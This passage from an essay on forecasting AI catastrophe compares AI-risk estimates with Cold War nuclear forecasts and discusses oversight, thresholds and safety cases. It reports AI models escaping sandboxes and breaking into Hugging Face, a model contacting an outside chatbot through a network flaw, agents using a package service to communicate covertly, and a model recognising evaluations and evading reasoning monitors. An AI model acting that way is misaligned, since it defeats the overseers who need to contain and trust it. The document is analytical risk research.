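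Suppose that 100 groups each attack ten times a year, 5 per cent of attacks succeed, and each successful attack does $1 million in damage. The expected damage is $50 million a year. If AI raises each of these four factors by half, the damage grows about fivefold (1.5⁴), to roughly $250 million. Likewise, a panel that overestimates each factor by half will overestimate the damage about fivefold, and experts who share an outlook are likely to err in the same direction on all four.

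Unlike asking for one overall number, this method shows readers which step the experts disagree about, and companies and police can measure some of the steps. Cybercrime also has a base rate. Losses reported to the FBI rose from $10.3 billion in 2022 to nearly $21 billion in 2025, or about 27 per cent a year. The median LEAP expert expects $46 billion in 2031 if AI progress is slow and $70 billion if it is rapid, which means growth of 14 or 22 per cent a year. Even in the rapid case, losses would grow more slowly than they have recently. If the recent trend continued, they would reach about $86 billion. A trend based on three years is unreliable, but trend lines did as well as the forecasters in the 2022 tournament.

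Expert forecasts of AI risk are usually conditional, and the condition can come true while the experts still think it is years away. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 study, *Forecasting LLM-enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity estimated the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths. Their median was 0.3 per cent, rising to 1.5 per cent if AI could match a team of top virologists on a test of laboratory problem-solving. Most of them expected this to happen after 2030, but the researchers found that a model released in April 2025 had already done it. By their own reasoning, the experts should have been using the 1.5 per cent figure, or 0.4 per cent if they trusted the safeguards on AI models.

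#### The Compton constant

In 2025, the physicist Max Tegmark and three colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology proposed that AI companies calculate the "Compton constant", the probability that a race to build AGI ends with people losing control of AI. *The Guardian* reported in May of that year that Tegmark's own estimate was about 90 per cent.

One proposal for controlling an AI system that is smarter than people is to have a weaker, trusted system supervise it. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) treats this as a game that the supervisor wins or loses, and rates the players by Elo score, as in chess. A player rated *d* points lower wins with probability 1/(1 + 10^(*d*/400)), so a supervisor rated 400 points lower has a 1 in 11 chance of winning.

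The researchers had language models of different strengths play four games, in which one side tried to deceive the other, argue for a false answer, hide malicious code or escape in a simulated conflict. From the results they estimated how each side's skill rises with its general ability. They also considered oversight in several steps, where each system that passes inspection supervises a slightly stronger one. With the best number of steps and a gap of 400 points in general ability between the first supervisor and the strongest system, supervision succeeded 52 per cent of the time in the debating game, 14 per cent in the deception game and 9 or 10 per cent in the other two. Success rates were lower with larger gaps.

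Extra steps help only if the game favours the supervisor. If the supervisor starts each step with an advantage worth 400 points, a single step across a 400-point gap succeeds half the time. With two steps of 200 points, each succeeds 76 per cent of the time and both succeed 58 per cent of the time. With four steps, all succeed only 52 per cent of the time, because there are more chances to fail. With no advantage, one step succeeds 9 per cent of the time and two steps both succeed 6 per cent of the time.

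To get from these figures to a probability of losing control of the world, one has to assume a good deal more:

- The stronger system is trying to escape supervision.
- One lost game means that control is lost for good.
- The steps fail independently of one another.
- Patterns among the language models of 2025 continue far beyond any system that anyone has tested.
- Nobody uses any other safeguard.

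The first, second and last assumptions push the probability up, and the third could push it either way. A flaw that all the supervisors share would disable them together, as one cause disabled several safety devices at once at Goldsboro. But the multiplication above could also overstate the risk, since supervisors that succeed once may be the kind that succeed every time.

LA-602, the 1946 report on igniting the atmosphere, also used pessimistic assumptions, but they strengthened its reassuring conclusion. Pessimistic assumptions that lead to a figure of 90 per cent show much less, because more realistic ones might give 90 per cent or 9 per cent. The paper with the 90 per cent figure is more useful as a measurement of which kinds of supervision work best, and the name is unfortunate for that purpose.

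### What the questions leave out

Models built from known steps tend to omit some of the ways harm could happen. The cyberattack models take their steps from a catalogue of techniques that hackers have already used, so they leave out new kinds of attack. They cover people who misuse AI, and the Compton constant covers AI that escapes its supervisors. Neither covers an accident between two companies' systems in which nobody intended harm and no system tried to escape.

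Broad questions such as the one about extinction avoid this problem because they count every cause, including those nobody has thought of. But forecasters must still have some causes in mind. LEAP asked about catastrophes that AI directly causes, and its panellists disagreed about what this includes. Some thought AI was becoming so entangled with every danger that they could hardly imagine a catastrophe without it, while others treated nuclear war and pandemics as largely separate. A war that began because one country feared another's AI would be hard to classify, much as an accidental explosion that looked like an attack was for the analysts of 1957.

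A threshold of a tenth of humanity also leaves out outcomes that kill few people. In the same survey, the median expert gave about a 25 per cent chance that, with rapid AI progress, two of today's eight largest democratic economies would become authoritarian by 2040. LEAP does ask about smaller disasters. The median expert gave a 62 per cent chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by 2050, and even odds that such an event, if it happened, would come by 2035. This forecast is more valuable than most estimates of extinction because it could be scored within a decade.

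### Whose estimate is it?

Just over half the respondents in RAND's 1964 study had ties to RAND. Organisers of AI risk forecasts now recruit more widely, but the estimates depend heavily on which groups they recruit from.

| Who answered | What they estimated | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 0.38% |
| AI experts in the same tournament | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 3% |
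| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or severe loss of power from AI, no date | 5% |
| Audience at a Harvard event | Nearly the same question as the researchers | 40–60% |

The last row comes from *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), which surveyed people who had chosen to attend a discussion of the subject. Its question added the word "unimpeded" in parentheses, and AI had progressed rapidly in the two years since the researchers' survey. But most of the difference in results probably comes from who attended. A newspaper could accurately report any of these numbers as the view of "people who follow AI risk".

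Experts in AI may also know little about its risks. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of 111 AI experts, found that many highly skilled researchers had little exposure to the main ideas of AI safety. Only 21 per cent had heard of "instrumental convergence", the argument that systems with very different goals would all have reason to seek resources and avoid being switched off. Researchers who have never met this argument have not considered and rejected it. On the other hand, people who study AI risk full time may have chosen the work because they were already worried, so selecting people who know about the risk may also select people who believe in it. No survey can fully separate the two.

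### Forecasters who build the systems

The Air Force forecast the most Soviet missiles and also wanted the most money to counter them. The leaders of AI companies have a similar interest in what they forecast, because an early date for AGI helps a company attract investors and staff. Digg reported in November 2026 that Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, provisionally put the chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028 at 65 per cent. The median LEAP expert, in the spring, expected AGI around 2050, if it came this century. Part of the gap comes from definitions, since LEAP's AGI must outperform the top tenth of professionals in every desk job at a reasonable cost, while Legg's need only match what people can typically do.

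The effect on forecasts of risk is harder to guess. In September 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, told a conference held by the news site Axios that there was a 25 per cent chance of things going "really, really badly". Such a statement could put off customers and invite regulation, so it is more credible than a reassuring one from the same person. But it could also support the argument that a careful company should build powerful AI first. Nobody could score the forecast, because a listener cannot tell whether Amodei meant extinction, dictatorship or mass unemployment.

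Among ordinary researchers, working in industry seems to make little difference to forecasts of AI risk. In the 2023 survey, the median estimate of the chance of extinction was 5 per cent in both industry and academia. Industry researchers gave extremely good outcomes a slightly higher chance, 12.75 per cent against 10 per cent. LEAP also limits the influence of any one employer. In its survey that included the Millennium Prize question, 57 of the 277 experts worked in industry, and the rest were academic computer scientists, economists and policy researchers.

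AI companies have information that outsiders lack, because their strongest models are often secret for months. Today's outside panels are in the same position as RAND's analysts, who saw only the Air Force's figures on Soviet missiles. But inside knowledge did not prevent a bad forecast in September 2026. OpenAI tried its unreleased model on all six remaining Millennium Prize problems, and its researcher Noam Brown said afterwards, "We didn't expect it to solve any." Brown and his colleagues had access to the model and an incentive to exaggerate its abilities, but they still underestimated it.

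### Forecasts by machines

AI systems now make forecasts themselves. In the spring 2026 round of FutureEval, a contest run by Metaculus (2026), 173 bots answered 297 questions about events in the following months, such as how many cars Tesla would deliver. A team of ten professional forecasters answered 99 of them for comparison. In "FutureEval Summer 2026 Results", Ben Wilson (December 2026) reports that the professionals led a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question in the next round, a statistical tie. The gap had been similarly small in the spring, but about 20 points a year before that. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* came to much the same conclusion on a different set of questions.

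AI models could help with some of these faults. A model can answer thousands of questions, so researchers can build a scored record much faster than with a human panel. Dalkey needed hundreds of questions with known answers before he could turn a group's self-ratings into expected errors. Researchers can also put the same question to a model in ten wordings and see whether the answers agree, which is hard to do with people, who remember their earlier answers.

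Bots do not solve the problem of forecasting extinction. Their record consists of questions that resolve within months, and in the 2022 tournament, accuracy on such questions was unrelated to views about long-term risk. Ten bots may also provide fewer than ten independent forecasts, because most run on a few companies' models, which were trained on much the same text, including the surveys and arguments described here. If that text is wrong about AI risk, the bots will all make the same error, like the five experts who had relied on the same mistaken report. The bots would also be assessing the products of the companies that trained their models.

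## How far does the nuclear comparison hold for AI policy?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued in a 2024 essay titled *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that governments should not act on numbers like these. They object to governments restricting AI because of a number that nobody can justify to the people those restrictions burden. They do not object to forecasting extinction as an academic exercise, and they accept that companies may find such forecasts useful.

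### The case against using the numbers

They think a forecaster can convince a sceptic by counting similar past cases, by deducing the answer from a trusted theory, or by pointing to a record of good judgement. They argue that none of these methods works for forecasting extinction by AI.

We can't estimate AI risk by counting past cases because there is no reference class of similar events. Researchers have tried using animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that none of these is relevant to whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

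The probability of an AI catastrophe can't be deduced because there is no theory to deduce it from. Asteroid risk is easier to estimate because astronomers can extrapolate from thousands of observed small impacts to the frequency of large ones, and physics gives the size that would cause a global catastrophe. But asteroids are a weaker exception than they seem, because estimating that size involves using nuclear test data to work out how much dust would darken the sky and ruin harvests. That calculation is closely related to the one for nuclear winter, which scientists still dispute.

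A good forecasting record is not enough, because the skill may not carry over to other subjects. We would not believe someone with a fine record on elections who announced that aliens would land within a year. Narayanan and Kapoor add that scoring past forecasts could not reveal that a forecaster exaggerates rare dangers. They imagine two forecasters who both report the true probability of every event, except that one never goes below 1 per cent. If true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the two differ on only one question in a hundred. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that the accurate forecaster would need about a hundred million forecasts to be 95 per cent sure of scoring higher under a logarithmic rule, and about a trillion under a squared-error rule.

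These figures are so large mainly because the two forecasters answer different questions, so luck outweighs the small difference in skill. About 100,000 questions would be enough if they answered the same ones, and about 1,000 if every question concerned an event with a true probability below 1 per cent. A simpler check is to look at 300 unrelated events to which someone gave a 1 per cent chance. If the forecasts were right, the chance that none of them would happen is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent. Researchers can therefore detect exaggeration of rare dangers. The lack of a reference class is the strong part of the argument, because researchers still have to judge whether skill on those 300 events carries over to AI.

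Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high, partly because people who worry about AI are drawn to forecasting it. This is plausible. Their other reason, that scoring rules push uncertain forecasters towards the top of their range, is less convincing. If a forecaster thinks the true risk is equally likely to be 1 per cent or 1 in 10,000, the scoring rule rewards an answer of about 0.5 per cent, but that is also the correct probability for the forecaster to act on.

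### What the replies establish

Hickman (2024), who discloses working for the forecasting site Metaculus, replied in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* that probabilities for such events are useful, including for policy. One of Hickman's arguments is that probabilistic forecasts let people track who has been right about AI progress. This is true of questions that resolve soon, which Narayanan and Kapoor also think are worth forecasting, but it does not help with forecasts of extinction.

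Aryeh Englander, a reader, gave a better reply in the comments on AI Snake Oil, Narayanan and Kapoor's newsletter. The essay claims that restricting AI development is unnecessary and would probably increase the danger. Englander pointed out that if nobody can estimate the danger, nobody can be confident in that claim either.

Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden of proof on those who want restrictions because, they argue, a state should not limit people's freedom based on beliefs that reasonable people can reject. This is a political principle and does not follow from the weakness of the forecasts. A government that lets companies build something dangerous also imposes a risk on people who may reasonably object to it.

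Any decision about a costly precaution also implies a judgement about how probable the catastrophe is, even if nobody states it. Suppose a catastrophe would kill 800 million people and a government values each life at $1 million, for a total loss of $800 trillion. A policy that cuts the risk by a tenth is then worth $80 trillion times the probability of the catastrophe. If the policy costs $10 billion, it is worthwhile when that probability is above about 1 in 8,000. If it costs $5 trillion, the probability has to be above about 6 per cent.

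In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters put the chance of a catastrophe on this scale at 2.1 per cent, and experts put it at 12 per cent. Both estimates justify the cheap policy, but only the experts' estimate justifies the expensive one. A wide range of estimates can therefore settle some decisions but not others. *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research* makes a similar argument without a precise estimate. It argues that even a 1 per cent chance that technology we may not survive will arrive within a decade calls for urgent research and precautions.

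The calculation's weak point is its assumption that the policy cuts the risk by a tenth. Another reader of the essay noted that a policymaker needs to know what an intervention would change, which an overall probability of doom does not show. We can estimate the risk from asteroids if nobody does anything, but there is no such baseline for AI because companies make their systems more controllable as part of making them useful.

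Forecasters can also agree on which risk is greater while disagreeing about the probabilities. The tournament's experts put the risk of extinction from AI eight times higher than the superforecasters did, but both groups thought AI more likely than nuclear war to cause extinction. Their agreement helps a government divide a research budget between the two risks, unless both groups are making the same mistake.

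Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that if they trusted any of the tournament's figures, it would be the superforecasters'. But on the near-term questions that have since resolved, the two groups were about equally accurate, and the superforecasters were further off on AI progress. This removes one reason for preferring the superforecasters' lower figure, though it does not show that the higher one is right.

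### What makes AI easier to forecast than nuclear war

AI produces many small outcomes that researchers can count, while RAND's analysts had no comparable results for a nuclear war. In June 2026 OpenAI described a way to simulate how a new model will behave after release. According to AI Brief (2026), the method drew on about 1.3 million anonymised conversations, and its predictions were typically off by a factor of 1.5. If it predicted 10 cases of some misbehaviour in every 100,000 conversations, the actual number would typically be 15 or about 7.

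Researchers can also put the same AI model in the same situation a thousand times and count how often it does something dangerous, but nobody can rerun the Cuban Missile Crisis to find out how often a submarine crew would fire its nuclear torpedo.

Near misses are more frequent with AI than they were with nuclear weapons, and the public learns of them sooner. The Soviet submarine's nuclear torpedo became public knowledge only after forty years. In July 2026, OpenAI models taking a cybersecurity test escaped their isolated environment and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI published a report on 26 August, and two outside research groups published their own.

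*OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), a Japanese news report from 日本時事新聞, gives exact times for a second case. On 20 September, a model in training used a flaw in its network settings to send questions to an outside chatbot. A monitor noticed within 15 minutes, a person began investigating 3 minutes later, and staff stopped the job after two and a half hours. Hellman wanted to estimate the risk of war from the steps in each crisis, and incidents like this one provide measured steps for a similar estimate of AI risk.

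There may be enough AI escapes for crude statistics. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI over at least 80 incidents in which the state says AI agents escaped their testing environments, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026). None of them caused a catastrophe. If these 80 are a fair sample of escapes, the chance that any one escape leads to catastrophe is below about 3.7 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence. This limit is weak and applies only to escapes by models like those of 2026.

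### What makes it harder

Physicists' theory of the atomic bomb was good enough to rule out igniting the atmosphere, but no comparable theory sets an upper limit on what the next AI model will do. Researchers can predict fairly well how much additional computing power will improve a model's text prediction, but they learn which new abilities come with that improvement by training and testing the model.

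AI developers can also discover failures late. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited use by the company's own staff revealed new kinds of failure in a model built for long tasks. Earlier tests had missed them, and OpenAI paused access. The designers of Castle Bravo also learned late how lithium-7 would react, but physicists could then measure the reaction and use the result in every later bomb. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) describes new complexity at each level of capability, so what engineers learn from one model may not hold for the next.

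A bomb also behaves the same way whether or not anyone is measuring it, but an AI model may not. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's "GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card" (November 2026), reports that the model showed more signs of recognising evaluations and in some tests was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. If a model passes 3,000 tests without a failure, its failure rate is probably below 1 in 1,000. But if it recognises nine in ten of those tests and behaves well because of it, only 300 are informative, and they show only that the failure rate is probably below 1 in 100. Tests that look like ordinary use reduce this problem, and OpenAI's simulation method does so to some extent.

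More organisations build advanced AI than built nuclear weapons in the early Cold War. Only five countries had tested a bomb by the end of 1964, whereas *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) assesses the safety policies of twelve companies. If each company independently had a 1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance that at least one would do so would be 1 − 0.99¹², or about 11 per cent. A thief can also copy a trained model as a computer file, so even a complete list of builders would not cover everyone who might use one.

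Evidence about AI goes out of date quickly because the technology changes so fast. Nuclear weapons also changed quickly, with yields growing about a thousandfold between 1945 and 1954, but AI companies release new models every few months. The model mainly responsible for the July break-in was about as large as GPT-5.6 Sol, and by mid-November OpenAI was selling GPT-6.2 Astra. In October, *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, warned that progress had outpaced several practices for managing risk.

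Some differences between AI and nuclear weapons make AI risk easier to forecast, but these apply mostly to the next few months and to frequent, minor failures. The differences that make it harder to forecast matter more for later, more capable systems. An AI company can forecast how often its next model will misbehave in ordinary use better than RAND could forecast a nuclear war. A forecast of human extinction from AI by 2100 is probably less reliable than RAND's forecasts of nuclear war, because RAND at least knew what the weapons would do to a city.

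### Did the Cold War numbers change decisions?

Some numbers did affect decisions, especially when engineers or commanders could use them to decide what to build or where to stand. The Castle task force kept its people far enough away for the worst-case yield, not just the most probable one. After the earlier goal of a 1 in 10 million chance of an accidental explosion, the Defense Department set limits in 1968 of 1 in a billion over a weapon's life in normal conditions and 1 in a million in an accident.

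Engineers could not have shown that a bomb met such limits by counting accidents, so they changed the design. They put the firing circuit behind a "strong link", a switch that blocks all but one unusual signal, and added a "weak link", a component that fails early in a fire and without which the bomb cannot detonate. They did not need to know how often aircraft would burn, as long as the weak link always failed before the strong link did. The coded locks RAND proposed had the same advantage.

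It is hard to point to any decision that depended on the RAND panel's estimate of a 10 per cent chance of war within ten years. The hotline between Washington and Moscow followed the Cuban missile crisis, which had frightened both governments. Forecasts of Soviet missile numbers had more influence. John F. Kennedy campaigned on the missile gap in 1960. Satellites then showed that there was no such gap, but the United States still went on to build 1,000 Minuteman missiles.

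OpenAI's decisions in 2026 followed the same pattern as the hotline. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, which OpenAI published in August, gives two reasons for slowing down: the Hugging Face incident and early evidence that the company's coming Astra model might be dangerously good at hacking. Neither reason was an estimate of the probability of disaster. The company paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

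### Limits on risk and rules with a visible trigger

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) found that companies were using capability thresholds, which define what a model can do before it needs stronger safeguards, but did not seem to use risk thresholds. It recommends first deciding how much risk is acceptable, then using that decision to set capability thresholds, and relying mainly on the capability thresholds from day to day.

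In the 2025 survey, biology and biosecurity specialists put the yearly chance of a large human-caused epidemic at 1.5 per cent if AI matched top virologists, or 0.4 per cent with safeguards. A government that would accept at most 0.5 per cent could require safeguards on any model that matches the virologists. Inspectors would then only have to check a test score. In the 1950s, the Army and the weapons analysts similarly turned a limit on accidents nationwide into a goal for each bomb.

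Companies often skip the first step. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) points out that capability thresholds stand in for risk without measuring its likelihood or severity, and often leave out outside conditions, such as how many people want to attack. Many organisations also judge a model by its marginal risk, the risk it adds to a baseline, but they choose different baselines. If the baseline is the riskiest model already on the market and each release raises the risk by a fifth, ten releases multiply the risk by about six (1.2¹⁰), though each increase looks small.

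The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which grades AI companies on safety, recommends quantitative thresholds tied to risk. Such thresholds would make the companies' choices easier to criticise, but they work only if someone can estimate the risk. For the worst outcomes, estimates differ by a factor of ten or a hundred.

A rule with a visible trigger avoids this problem when people apply it, and some laws already contain such rules. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers models that fall under two of these laws. California's frontier AI law starts at 10²⁶ computing operations in training, and the European Union's AI Act, as passed in 2024, presumed a systemic risk above 10²⁵. OpenAI's own threshold for "Critical" hacking ability depends instead on what a model can do. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, a model reaches it if, with the right tools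 and access, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, proposes something simpler still. A developer would file a short digital fingerprint of each new version of a model with an auditor, and could use that version only for safety testing until a fixed number of days had passed, perhaps 10 at first and later as many as 90.

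| Rule | What sets it off | Does applying it take a probability? |
|---|---|---|
| Army's 1955 limits on accidental explosions | Estimated accidents a year exceed the limit | Yes |
| Limit on the yearly chance of an AI-assisted epidemic | Estimated chance exceeds the limit | Yes |
| Safety case (an argument that a system is safe enough) | Reviewers find the argument unconvincing | Usually, to decide what is safe enough |
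| OpenAI's Critical threshold for hacking | Tests show that a model has the ability | No |
| Legal threshold for computing power | Training uses more than a set number of operations | No |
| Minimum testing period | The developer files a new version | No |
| Automatic pause in OpenAI's research | Monitors detect that a model has reached the internet | No |

Rules with a visible trigger still depend on estimates, because somebody has to choose 10 days instead of 90. But people can argue about that choice once and in public, before a company has billions of dollars at stake. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, an American proposal from November 2026, would have government agencies set hazard levels for AI, modelled on those for nuclear facilities. The nuclear levels depend largely on how much radioactive material a building holds, which an inspector can weigh. AI has no such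 quantity, so its levels would have to depend on tests that models may recognise as tests.

### Safety cases

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) defines a safety case as an organised argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The company has to show that the system is safe, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden of proof on those who want restrictions. But Feakins, Habli and Morgan, in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, describe the standard as "acceptably safe", and reviewers cannot judge whether a system meets it without some idea of how much risk is too much.

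OpenAI calls safety cases an aspiration and acknowledges that it is hard to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, describes the process the company uses for now. A model has to pass a safety review before it moves from research to use by staff, and again before public release. If the evidence falls short, the company can stop training or hold the model back, as it temporarily did with GPT-6.1 Astra.

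The company trains the model to behave as intended, isolates it, blocks dangerous requests and actions, and monitors it. But these layers of protection can fail together, as the bomb's safety devices did at Goldsboro. In the Hugging Face incident, the models got past two barriers through one internal service, which supplied software packages. They used it to pass messages between agents that were supposed to be separate and to reach the internet.

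OpenAI also oversees itself. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, an internal advisory group makes recommendations that the company's leaders can reject, a power the Future of Life Institute wants to end. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* allows the company to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, so the requirements give the least protection when companies are racing each other.

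In *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, a post on the AI Futures Project's blog, Westover (2026) argues that outside auditors would not solve this because nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable of great harm is safe. Auditors would have to rely on unprincipled judgement while companies pressed them to approve. Westover compares safety-case-based pacing to driving at a cliff and planning to brake near the edge, and prefers fixed rules, such as barring companies from using any model less than six months old for AI research.

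Westover is right about the science, and OpenAI's own description of safety cases is largely consistent with that view. But fixed rules have drawbacks too. A six-month delay applies equally to harmless and dangerous models, and it might delay AI for too long, which is Westover's own worry about safety cases. A company can also combine the two approaches by using a fixed waiting period to gather evidence for a safety case.

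On 30 November, the day Westover's post appeared, OpenAI proposed a visible trigger of its own. In *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run the company, call for shared limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. They would measure capability by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text, according to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026). A lower score is better. A perplexity of 8 means the model is, on average, as unsure of the next word as if it were choosing among eight equally likely words. They do not say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it.

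Perplexity is much easier to measure than the probability of losing control, but a limit chosen because it is easy to measure can leave other dangers unrestricted, as one did in the Cold War. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit missile launchers, which their satellites could count, but not warheads. Both countries put several warheads on each missile, so the number of warheads grew while launchers stayed within the agreement. A limit on perplexity would likewise leave a company free to run more copies of a permitted model, and OpenAI used up to 10,000 copies at once to solve the Navier–Stokes problem.
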